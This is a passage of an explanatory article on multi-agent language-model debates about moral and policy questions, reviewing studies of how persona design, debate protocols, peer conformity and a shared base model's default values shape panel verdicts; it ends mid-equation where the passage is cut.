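# How design choices and the shared base model determine the outcome of simulated moral deliberation

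## What is a simulated moral deliberation, and what does its designer decide?

A simulated moral deliberation is a staged discussion of a moral question among language-model agents that ends in one or more verdicts. Each agent is software that writes its contributions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The designer gives each agent a moral view or role to represent, such as Kantian ethics or an intensive-care nurse, sets the question, lets the agents answer one another, and turns their final positions into a verdict, usually by a vote. Ethicists have proposed such panels to help hospital ethics committees, and other groups have built them for drafting policy, teaching and exploring philosophical positions.

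A simulated moral deliberation produces text that reads like the minutes of a committee. Its designer chooses the members, writes down their convictions, and fixes the agenda and the voting rule, and often a single language model writes every speech. The verdict may be the position that held up best in argument, but it may also reflect the designer's choices or the shared model.

### How one model becomes several speakers

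Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable words. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 0.7 it works out to about 0.51, and two separate draws would give different words roughly six times in ten. Because each word affects the probabilities of those that follow, an early difference can grow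 into a different argument.

A run is one complete execution of a debate, and two runs of the same setup can differ by chance. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature 0 and in almost every run at 0.7. Differently worded outputs can still express the same verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, three times each with the same prompt. The verdict varied across the three attempts in about 4% of cases for GPT-4.1 and about 13% for DeepSeek V3, and the average for the four models was about 8%. In a panel, it is more likely that at least one vote will change. If six agents each varied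 independently at the average rate, all six votes would stay the same across three runs only about 60% of the time.

To get several speakers out of one model, the designer gives each speaker its own system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and that the software silently places ahead of everything else. The instructions that tell an agent whom to speak for are its persona. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes the text the model receives but not its weights (the numbers fixed by training). All the personas therefore share a base model, which here means the finished language model that generates the words. (Some technical writing uses the term for a model before its final training.) Developers train such a model first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions, and finally to produce the kind of answer that people marked as acceptable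 rather than the kind they rejected. A Kantian persona and a utilitarian persona on the same base model share the effects of all three stages.

### One debate, step by step

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes a system called ADEPT, which begins with a question and a list of options. In the scenario, a hospital region in England has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients who need one. Zohny wrote the scenario and four allocation rules, drawing on official crisis guidance. The agents could criticise the rules, and some drafted improved ones, but they could vote only for one of the original four.

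The designer next fills the panel's seats, each of which carries a voice and a vote. Zohny filled six, each with a persona defined in a file. The file lists the persona's central principle, typical questions, decision criteria, style of argument and "forbidden moves". For example, the Deontologist may not appeal to consequences as decisive reasons, and the Consequentialist may not appeal to intrinsic rights unless consequences justify them. A persona's file may therefore settle much of its vote before the deliberation starts. Zohny ran every persona on one base model, OpenAI's o3, at temperature 0.7.

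Then the agents make opening statements and rebuttals. For each turn, the software assembles a new prompt from the persona, the scenario, the options and the earlier dialogue. An agent sees an argument only if the protocol includes its text in that prompt. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, when the debate stops and how a verdict is reached. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compare the two basic forms. In synchronous debate, all agents answer at once in each round and see the others' answers only afterwards. In round-robin debate, they answer in turn and see what earlier speakers said in the same round, so only the first speaker ever gives an opinion free of influence. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a mixed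 system that opens with a simultaneous round and continues in sequence.

The designer decides when the deliberation stops. ADEPT stops after the rebuttals, whatever the state of the argument. Sachdeva and van Nuenen let their models continue until they agreed or had completed four rounds. Under this rule, a debate can end before either model has read the other's answer. In the synchronous version, this happened on 53 to 66% of dilemmas, depending on the pairing, because the two models agreed in the first round.

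ADEPT then holds a secret ballot, and the option with the most votes wins. Other designers have a judge model read the debate and pick the outcome. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a moderator model drafts a compromise, three stakeholder agents ask for changes, and the moderator writes a second proposal that they can only accept or reject, so the agents vote on text that a model wrote. ADEPT ends with a one-page summary by a "neutral" summariser agent, which might be all that a busy committee reads.

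Leaving the summary aside, one can write the verdict as a function of everything that went into it:

*V* = *f*(*Q*, *S*, *W*, *M*, *O*, *T*, *A*, *ε*)

| Input | Who usually sets it | What readers usually see | What they would want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q*, question and options | Designer or client | The full text | Would a rewording change the answer? |
| *S*, seats | Designer, sometimes a model | The list of members | Whose view is missing? |
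| *W*, persona wording | Designer | Often only a description | Would a paraphrased persona vote the same way? |
| *M*, base model | Designer picks it, a developer trains it | The name, seldom the exact version | Do its own values speak through every persona? |
| *O*, order of speaking | Designer or software default | Sometimes | Do early speakers pull the rest along? |
| *T*, stopping rule | Designer or software default | Usually the number of rounds | Would one more round reverse the result? |
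| *A*, aggregation rule, or a judge | Designer | The rule, less often the judge's prompt | Would the same final positions give another verdict under another rule? |
| *ε*, chance | Nobody, though the designer sets the temperature and the number of runs | Often a single run | How often does the verdict come back? |

In the neighbouring field of software engineering, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of the papers it examined named the language model, 16% gave its exact version, and 70% reported at least one setting such as the temperature. Zohny discloses much more than that, having published the code, the persona files and the transcripts. The eight inputs are a simplification. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies of debate among language models, counts roughly a dozen interacting design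 decisions behind any such debate, and finds that the field settled on its usual pattern by convention rather than systematic comparison. Even with only two options each, a dozen decisions would allow 4,096 ways to set up a debate on one question.

### What the verdicts are for

How much these design choices matter depends on what the user wants from the debate. Zohny's case for simulated ethics committees starts from the fact that real ones are slow and consider each case with only one set of members, so nobody learns what a different mix would have recommended. A simulated panel can reconsider the same case with different members in an afternoon.

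*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policy work, designed around needs that United Nations stakeholders had expressed. The user enters a policy scenario, and a first module draws up the roster of stakeholders: either a language model proposes the relevant demographic divisions and a value system for each persona, or the user supplies both. The designers acknowledge that no later step can recover a stakeholder missing from the roster. In the debate module, every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The software uses the resulting map of arguments, not a vote, to determine whether there is a consensus. Further modules then write a report on the debate for each value system the user selects, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals among the options. If the agents fail to converge, the system reports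 that as a finding in its own right.

This design is more cautious than a single ballot, but it shifts the designer's decisions rather than removing them. For instance, when silence counts as concession, it matters when the debate stops, because an objection raised late may go unanswered. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should regard them as consultations with the population.

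When a simulated deliberation is used for teaching, the verdict hardly matters, and a lopsided debate can still help students practise spotting who a new technology might harm. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of about 75 minutes in which groups of students practise this in discussion with several persona agents and a moderator agent. The paper reports that the system had a positive influence on ethical sensitivity in a test with 45 undergraduates.

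The most ambitious use is philosophical. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents a council of agents who revise explicit, numbered beliefs under cross-examination, and it lets users choose the logic and the ethical system. Each agent tries to raise the strength of its thesis, which the software computes by default as the average strength of its claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. A thesis with five middling claims (0.6 each) therefore scores 0.5, higher than the 0.475 for a thesis that rests on one nearly certain claim (0.95). The formula deliberately rewards breadth, and there are reasons to want that, but it puts a moral view based on a single principle at a disadvantage before the debate begins.

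### The question as a counterfactual

The list of inputs leaves out the arguments because the setup produces them. It is uncertain whether the arguments then produce the verdict. Suppose a utilitarian persona votes for a lottery after a lawyer persona has warned about public trust. The warning may have changed the vote, or the base model may tend to choose lotteries under almost any persona, in which case the warning made no difference. The transcript would look the same either way. Zohny raises this worry about ADEPT's result, in which two differently composed panels chose the same ventilator rule. An uninstructed leaning in o3 might explain the agreement.

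An experimenter can test what a verdict depends on in two ways. The first is to change the arguments while keeping the setup fixed, by cutting a rebuttal from the transcript, replacing it with a weaker one, or hiding the other agents' speeches. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses the last method in debates on Korean policy questions, with a "sealed monologue" in which each agent sees only its own past turns. The second is to keep the transcript and change the setup. For example, a four-to-two vote produces a verdict under majority rule but not under a unanimity rule, even if the arguments are identical.

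The second kind of test rarely isolates a single change as cleanly, because adding a seat or changing the speaking order also changes the speeches. Repeated runs are then needed to tell the effect from chance. If the verdict changes with the arguments, it may be responding to their quality or only to their length. A verdict that never changes may mean that the question has one defensible answer or that the base model has a fixed opinion. Some dependence on the setup is desirable, because a new seat can introduce a consideration that the others lacked, but changing the speaking order does not have this benefit.

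Most research on debate among language models has asked whether debate makes answers more accurate. General knowledge and reasoning is the most common field of application in the survey by Motger and colleagues, and much of the rest is mathematics and science, where researchers score the outcome against questions with known answers. With an answer key, researchers can rank two setups by their scores, treat any sensitivity to speaking order as error, and adopt the better setup without knowing why it works. Without one, a difference between two setups' verdicts doesn't show which setup is better. Jang and colleagues argue that agreement among agents is evidence of correctness on tasks with verifiable answers, but that this reasoning does not carry over to deliberation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva add that when a moral verdict changes with presentation, one cannot dismiss the change as noise around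 a true value.

There may be a right way to share out 32 ventilators, but there is no agreed answer to score a panel's verdict against. Of the obvious substitutes, the majority view on a Reddit forum shows only how far a model agrees with the people who comment there, and a set of moral questions that everyone answers alike covers only cases for which nobody would convene a panel. Giovannelli and Kent argue that the real value of debate lies in questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. They may well be right, but debate would then be most valuable on questions where accuracy can't be scored. Counterfactual tests still work on those questions because they don't need an answer key. They can show that changing only the speaking order changed the verdict, but not which verdict was better.

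## Do the agents change position because of each other's arguments?

An agent might change its vote during a debate for at least four reasons other than persuasion. Its answer might vary by chance from one attempt to the next. Repeating the question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The agent's own speeches become part of its next prompt, so they can change its answer even if no other agent speaks. The agent may also respond to how many other agents disagree with it rather than to their arguments.

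To separate these causes, experimenters use no-peer controls, in which an agent reconsiders or keeps talking without seeing the others. The simplest control repeats the question, while a fuller one lets the agent read its own earlier answer or speeches. Experimenters can then add the other agents' verdicts, and after that their reasons, and compare each condition with the previous one to estimate the effect of the added information. The comparison is only fair if the agents, their starting positions and the number of turns stay the same.

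### Debates and sealed monologues

The most thorough test of this kind uses Korean policy questions, which involve values but are not moral dilemmas. Jang and colleagues assigned six citizen personas to each debate, three on each side of a two-option question, such as whether penalties or voluntary efforts should come first in environmental policy. The agents spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and read everything said so far. Before the debate and after each round, every agent also reported which position it was closer to in a private survey that was kept out of the transcript. The researchers repeated the experiment with six language models from four developers.

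Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides during the debates, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. These are the usual signs that a debate has worked. The researchers then reran the debates as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own past turns. The table shows the results for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, as the average number of agents (out of six) who supported the first-named option at the end. Each run began with three supporting it.

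| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue | Extra room-by-room difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | −0.05 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | +1.20 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Renewable-energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | +0.45 |
| Childcare support or better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | +0.25 |
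| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Easier housing loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | +0.30 |

On most questions, the agents took nearly the same final positions whether or not they could hear each other. For five of the six models, the average gap between debate and monologue was within half an agent. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, whose debates ended with somewhat more support for the first option than its monologues.

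Peers can change the outcomes of individual rooms without changing the average. Suppose two rooms both end three to three as monologues, but as debates one ends five to one and the other one to five. The average is three either way. Jang and colleagues therefore measured how far each debate ended from its own monologue, then subtracted how far two runs of the same monologue ended from each other, since that much difference arises by chance. The last column of the table shows what remained. Pooled over the questions, it was between 0.2 and 0.6 agents per room, depending on the model, and was distinguishable from zero in five of six models.

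So peers do influence the agents, and for GPT-6-sol their influence was greatest on the choice between penalties and voluntary efforts. This was the only question that divided its personas before the debate, with 43% choosing penalties. On each of the other six, at least 79% had chosen the same side. Peers may have more influence where the base model has no strong leaning, but a single divided question is weak evidence. A designer can't find such questions by looking for public controversy. Koreans in the national survey split 53 to 47 on the housing question, while 98% of the personas gave the same answer.

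It is less clear why agents change position in a monologue. Writing the speeches seems to matter, because when the researchers repeated the survey without speeches, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed but the rooms stayed close to their even start. This also rules out unusual starting answers as the main cause. Seating three opponents of a position that nearly every persona supports requires picking unusual answers, and these tend to change when the question is repeated. If they explained most of the shift, repeating the survey should have tipped the rooms too. An agent that lists considerations for three rounds may argue itself out of its first answer, in which case arguments would still be the cause, but they would come from the base model itself.

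The agents' starting positions also had little effect on the outcome. Jang and colleagues filled some rooms entirely with supporters of one option and others entirely with its opponents. On six of the seven questions, both kinds of room ended close to each other and to the balanced rooms. With the smaller GPT-6-luna, rooms in which all six agents started out against putting childcare support first ended with all six in favour. With GPT-6-sol, the rooms ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey, which suggests that the model leans that way by default.

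### One line that stops the movement

In the experiments so far, no prompt reminded an agent of its starting position. The researchers also added a line naming the side each agent supported, but only to its first-round prompt. The agents could still read their opponents' arguments. With GPT-6-sol, the share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. With the other five models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%.

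The line seems to work through the agent's own speeches. In a further run, GPT-6-sol agents argued an assigned side in an opening statement, and none of them left it. The researchers then asked each agent for its position with its own turns hidden, and 47% changed sides. Hiding the turns of a colleague on the same side had no such effect. The agents' tendency to repeat their earlier verdicts therefore came from the record of what they had said. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were staying consistent, persuading themselves by repeating their reasons, or treating the reminder as an order.

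Moral panels usually anchor their agents much more firmly than this. The personas in Zohny's ventilator panel, for instance, came with a central principle and a list of forbidden moves. If one line in a prompt can hold nearly every agent in place, a deontologist may keep its vote through a whole debate even when the objections are strong. Depending on the setup, similar arguments can change the minds of half the agents or none of them.

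The researchers also tested whether an argument's persuasiveness depends on its stated source. They modelled agents on respondents in a 2017 deliberative poll, in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each agent read a statement against its own position, with the same wording under every label. Among the GPT-6-sol agents, 74.5% switched to the statement's side when it had no label, 33.5% when it was attributed to an expert, 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was presented as the agent's own last turn. The size of the effects varied across the six models, but in every model fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Labelling every speech in a debate with a colleague's name may therefore weaken the arguments the debate is meant to test.

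The poll also included a three-day session with a real panel, during which the share in favour of resuming construction (among those who took a side) went from 59.3% to 59.2%. The simulated debates moved that share by up to 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting. Here too, the monologues ended fairly close to the debates, at most nine points away. The human figures don't show how many people changed their minds in opposite directions, but they are a reminder that the size of a shift in opinion doesn't measure the quality of the deliberation.

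### Why a good transcript is weak evidence

The text of a debate might show whether agents were really persuaded. Researchers who study human deliberation score speeches for how well the speaker justifies a position, appeals to the common good and respects the other side. Jang and colleagues had two language models from other developers apply such scales, after finding that GPT-6-sol rated its own justifications more generously than those models did. They compared rooms in which 47% of agents changed sides with rooms in which restating or arguing a position kept every agent on its original side.

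Groups in which no agent changed position scored higher on respect than groups in which agents did (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). They also scored higher on reciprocity, which measures how often a speaker took up a specific earlier point (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1), and more of their agents gave reasons for both sides (86% against 61%). Justification was about equal, and only appeals to the common good were slightly more frequent where agents changed their minds. Agents reasoning alone scored at least as high as agents in debates on all three scales that apply to a single speaker. Agents can therefore debate respectfully and respond to each other's points without changing position, and an agent can also reach a well-justified change of position alone.

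The scales used to score the speeches are not very reliable. When two of the researchers scored a sample by hand, their agreement on justification was 0.19, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But better scoring would probably not show whether the agents persuade each other, because the scores describe only the speeches, and persuasion depends on how a speech affects a later vote. The transcripts may still be useful to human readers, who can weigh the reasons in them whether or not any agent did. Over a debate, the average agent went from 2.3 distinct reasons to 4.1.

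### Verdicts and reasons on factual questions

Sealed monologues remove everything the peers contribute, both verdicts and reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of a colleague's verdict from that of the reasons behind it. The study uses factual multiple-choice questions with known answers, and its agents are five copies of one model (GPT-4o) without personas. The researchers started with 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of demanding exam-style problems, and kept the 1,040 usable ones on which the five copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

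Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer. Agents changed 36.98% of their answers when they reconsidered alone (self-reflection), 46.85% when they saw the answers the other four had chosen (stance-only), and 50.56% when they saw the others' reasons as well (full-reasoning). The changes in the full-reasoning condition can't all be attributed to debate, because more than a third of answers changed without any. Identical copies had already disagreed on these questions, so the answers were probably less stable than usual.

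The difference between the first and second figures, about 10% of answers, is the net result of changes in both directions, not the share of answers that the peers' verdicts affected. Of the 5,200 answers, 1,094 changed when the agent saw its peers' verdicts but not in self-reflection, and 581 changed in self-reflection but not when the agent saw the verdicts, a difference of 513. Seeing the verdicts appears to have unsettled some agents and steadied others, though chance accounts for part of both numbers. Hao and colleagues therefore look only at the 3,277 answers that did not change in self-reflection. Of these, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw the verdicts, which they call strict conformity. Another 487 changed to a peer's answer only when the agent also saw the peers' reasons.

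The 29.3% probably overstates influence somewhat, because it relies on a single self-reflection answer per agent and question. An agent that kept its answer once might have changed it if it had reflected alone a second time. On another set of questions, identical calls to the model gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by running their monologues twice.

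Judged against the known answers, 349 of the 960 conforming changes corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Correct answers from peers attracted agents more strongly than wrong ones did, even after the researchers allowed for how many peers already agreed with the agent. This is good evidence that agents can learn from each other. The 487 changes that required reasons are less encouraging, since 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. Evidently, a peer's explanation could persuade an agent even when it was incorrect.

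Sharing reasons did not make the group's verdicts more accurate overall than self-reflection did. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.17% after self-reflection and 45.87% after full reasoning, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with self-reflection, sharing reasons corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens. This fits earlier research, cited by Hao and colleagues, that attributes much of the benefit of debate to the first majority vote.

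In a further experiment, the researchers constructed the four peers' answers themselves and found that agents were much more likely to answer correctly when more peers were correct. The share of agents answering correctly was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. On a factual question this kind of deference can be sensible, because several independent answers that agree are more likely to be right. It is harder to defend on a moral panel where one base model generates every agent's answers and the designer chose how many agents would hold each view.

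Hao and colleagues studied a single round of revision without personas, so their percentages will not carry over to a panel of ethicists. Even on factual questions, the percentages vary widely between models. In self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the control also affects the result. On the second set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A designer could still run the same three-way comparison on a ventilator question, but couldn't sort the resulting changes into corrections and errors.

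### The utilitarian shift in groups

The best-known result on moral questions is that groups of agents become more willing to harm one person for the benefit of many. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six language models a set of moral dilemmas. In one, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. In the "personal" version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the "impersonal" version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that ends the patient's life. In the solo condition, a model rated the acceptability of such acts from 1 to 7 by itself. In the group condition, two or three agents discussed the case for six rounds, and then each gave a private rating on the same scale.

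In personal dilemmas, all six models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after a group discussion. Pooled across models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.9 times those in the solo condition. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas. Human groups show a similar shift, which psychologists attribute to greater sensitivity to consequences, but the mechanism varied among the language models. Some became less sensitive to moral norms in groups, and others became more impartial between people. According to Keshmirian and colleagues' conference poster, Gemma3 became more utilitarian only where the act stayed within moral norms, while Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to act whenever acting brought the greater benefit. Group discussion thus seems to have no fixed moral effect, so a designer would need to know the base model to correct for it.

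The solo and group conditions differ in more than the presence of peers. A solo agent reflected once, while a group agent went through six rounds before its final rating. The group prompt also set consensus as the goal and invited agents to adjust their opinions. In people, reflection alone can change moral judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms but not to consequences. That would work against a utilitarian shift, but language models may not respond to reflection as people do. The main comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of further reflection.

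Keshmirian and colleagues recognised the problem and added a no-peer control called self-debate, in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a machine-written summary of the paper, reports that self-debate produced no significant shift. If this second-hand account is right, the moral case differs from most of the Korean policy debates, and the shift needs a second agent. The result doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because it is compatible with a smaller shift under self-debate, and an instruction to criticise one's own reasoning differs from an instruction to reach consensus.

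Even when an agent changes its rating only if it has a peer, the peer's argument may not be the cause. Every speech in these discussions ended with the speaker's current rating, so an agent could follow the rating rather than the argument. In one discussion, two agents consider a parent who must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor or lose both. The first agent rates the choice 2 and its partner answers with 3. The ratings then climb to 4, 5 and finally 6, with each agent praising the other's adjustment. From about the fifth turn, the speeches mostly repeat earlier points, yet the ratings still rise. The points may have become more persuasive with repetition, or each agent may have been matching the other's rating and adding a little. A condition in which the agents exchange only ratings would help to distinguish between these explanations.

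The researchers also gave some agents an explicit moral style. Between the first round and the end, pairs of deontologists moved 0.38 towards utilitarian ratings, whereas pairs of a deontologist and a utilitarian moved 0.32 away from them. The partner's arguments may have caused these shifts, but the same pattern would appear if both kinds of pair were drifting towards the base model's usual rating and that rating lay between their starting points. Sealed monologues with the same personas would distinguish the two explanations.

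In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) find that interaction among language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A designer therefore cannot assume that a panel will repeat what its base model would say alone. But because interaction can also change a verdict by creating a new collective bias, a changed verdict is not enough to show that the agents' arguments changed it.

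### What an argument-driven debate would have to show

To test whether the arguments produced a moral verdict, a designer could start by running the same agents in three conditions: a monologue in which each agent reasons alone, a debate in which they see only each other's verdicts, and a full debate. In an invented example, a panel of six begins evenly divided over a ventilator lottery. Over many runs, an average of 1.5 agents stop supporting the lottery in monologue, 2.2 when they see only verdicts, and 2.4 in full debate. The peers then account for a net movement of 0.9 agents, of which 0.7 comes from their verdicts and only 0.2 from their reasons. If two runs of the full debate typically differ by half an agent, the designer would need many runs to be confident that the 0.2 is real. The designer would also have to compare individual runs, since opposite effects can cancel out in the averages.

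Even when giving reasons clearly changes agents' positions, the cause might be the extra text and not its content. To check, the designer could replace a strong objection with a weak one of the same length, under the same speaker's label. If as many agents still changed sides, the quality of the objection did not cause the changes. The test is worth running on arguments both for and against the base model's preferred option. If only the arguments for it move agents, though those against it are equally careful, the debate may only be giving the model chances to return to its default.

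These tests only work if the agents can change position. If every prompt restates the persona's principle, the votes might be identical in all three conditions however good the arguments were. The designer would then have to loosen the personas before the comparison could show anything, which would give the base model's own tendencies more influence over the votes.

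## How far do the base model's own values speak through every persona?

Without a persona, a language model still answers moral and political questions, and on many of them it gives the same answer almost every time. That answer is its default stance. A persona drifts when its position moves towards the default for reasons other than the arguments in the debate. If one base model writes for all six seats on a panel, drift can make the six assigned views nearly the same.

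### Where a default stance comes from

A model can acquire a default stance that its developers didn't intend. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and repeatedly asked them 550 value-laden questions during training. Most of the change in the models' stances came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the training. The same model became more favourable to immigration after training on Alpaca, a general set of machine-written instructions and answers. Subsequent preference training usually changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express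 nearly the same values.

Training can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on survey answers that mixed the opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in controlled proportions. When the models answered directly, they gave the larger group's opinion more often than it appeared in the training data. When they reasoned first, their answers roughly matched the mix.

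Moral leanings vary between models too. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. They scored the models' reasons from −1 (all about duties, rights and fairness) to +1 (all about outcomes). Preference training moved OLMo 2 32B from 0.26 to 0.15. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.08, while a version with extra training in reasoning scored 0.26. Every model relied more on outcomes when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. A designer therefore can't measure a model's moral default once and assume it applies to every question.

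The same base model writes every persona's speeches, so its default values can affect which objections a persona concedes, which arguments it makes well, and what position it reaches after several turns.

### Debates that end near the default

The evidence for drift goes back to *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and added a default agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". A Republican, a Democrat and the default agent then took turns debating gun violence, racism, climate change or illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10 in a survey kept out of the transcript. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different life stories and averaged the ratings. Their main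 results come from GPT-3.5, with similar patterns in Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, though all three models are now long out of date.

The default agent hardly moved, and the other two moved towards it. On three of the topics the default was closer to the Democrat's position, so the Republican moved much further. On illegal immigration the default favoured neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle. The shifts were largest in the first round and small after the third.

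The default agent's speeches might have caused this, so the researchers also ran the debates without it. The partisans still drifted in the same direction. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate, with or without a default agent present. People, by contrast, often harden their views in like-minded groups. Persuasion by an opponent can't explain the Republican pairs' result, since neither agent had an opposing view.

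The researchers then changed the default. They put 100 political questions to a Republican agent, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral on the 2,000 answers. When they reran the debates with the original persona texts, the ratings moved in the Republican direction. On climate change, even the Democrat's ratings fell. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating dropped from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much the training could change the model. A further round of preference training lowered it to 0.4. The personas' instructions stayed the same, so the base model must have caused the change. But part of the change may have come from the model writing different arguments, so the experiment can't show how much each agent reverted to the new default.

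An invented example shows how much a modest pull can matter. Suppose a persona opposes a proposal and starts at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the default is 7, and each round closes one fifth of the remaining gap. After *t* rounds, the persona's position is

*x* = 7 − 5 × 0.8^*t*

The opponent moves to 3, then 3.8, and reaches about 4.4 after three rounds. A supporter who starts at 9 moves only to about 8.0 over those rounds, so the opponent concedes more. After five rounds the opponent is at about 5.4. If a rating above 5 counts as a vote in favour, the panel is divided after three rounds and unanimous after five, even though the calculation includes no arguments.

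### Newer models

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the design with Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. A separate model rated the speeches, so the results did not depend on the agents' ratings of themselves. Republicans again tended to move towards the neutral agent, which was usually closer to the Democrats. In the Llama debates on gun control, however, the Republican softened at first and then opposed it more strongly. Two Republicans with a neutral agent hardened their views on illegal immigration, as did two Democrats with a neutral agent on gun violence and abortion. With ten runs per setup, these exceptions are less certain than the general pattern, but they show that agents don't always drift towards the default.

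The Korean policy debates by Jang and colleagues extend the evidence to a 2026 model, GPT-6-sol. Groups of its personas usually ended up on the side the model seems to favour by default.

Some personas fail to represent their assigned values almost from the beginning. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) modelled 1,238 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The personas then had about six conversations each, in pairs, on topics such as the retirement age, and an evaluator model judged which values they expressed. The table uses the stricter of two standards. Its middle column comes from a smaller test of 82 personas that had assigned values but no demographic details.

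| Model | Expressed assigned values in the first two conversations | Same, without demographic details | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 32.1% | 39% | 6.4% |

These figures, which make drift look like a minor problem, may understate it. The average conversation lasted almost ten turns, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found the largest shifts in the first round of debate. Some of what Atif and colleagues count as failure at the start may therefore be drift that had already happened.

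The share of personas that came across as both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10% to 18% with GPT-4o and to almost 40% with the other two models, so the personas did not simply become more liberal either. Base models may be writing what they associate with a farmer or a pensioner from a given country instead of following the values in the instructions. The improvement without demographic details fits that explanation, but it can't be the only cause, because many personas still moved towards the survival end without them.

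A small leaning can also grow if agents copy one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choose investments together. At low temperature, a modest initial preference for US stocks became a consensus within one or two rounds, while at higher temperatures the groups resisted it better. Okawa explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets:

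*m*(next round) = tanh[*β*(*J* × *m* + *h*)]

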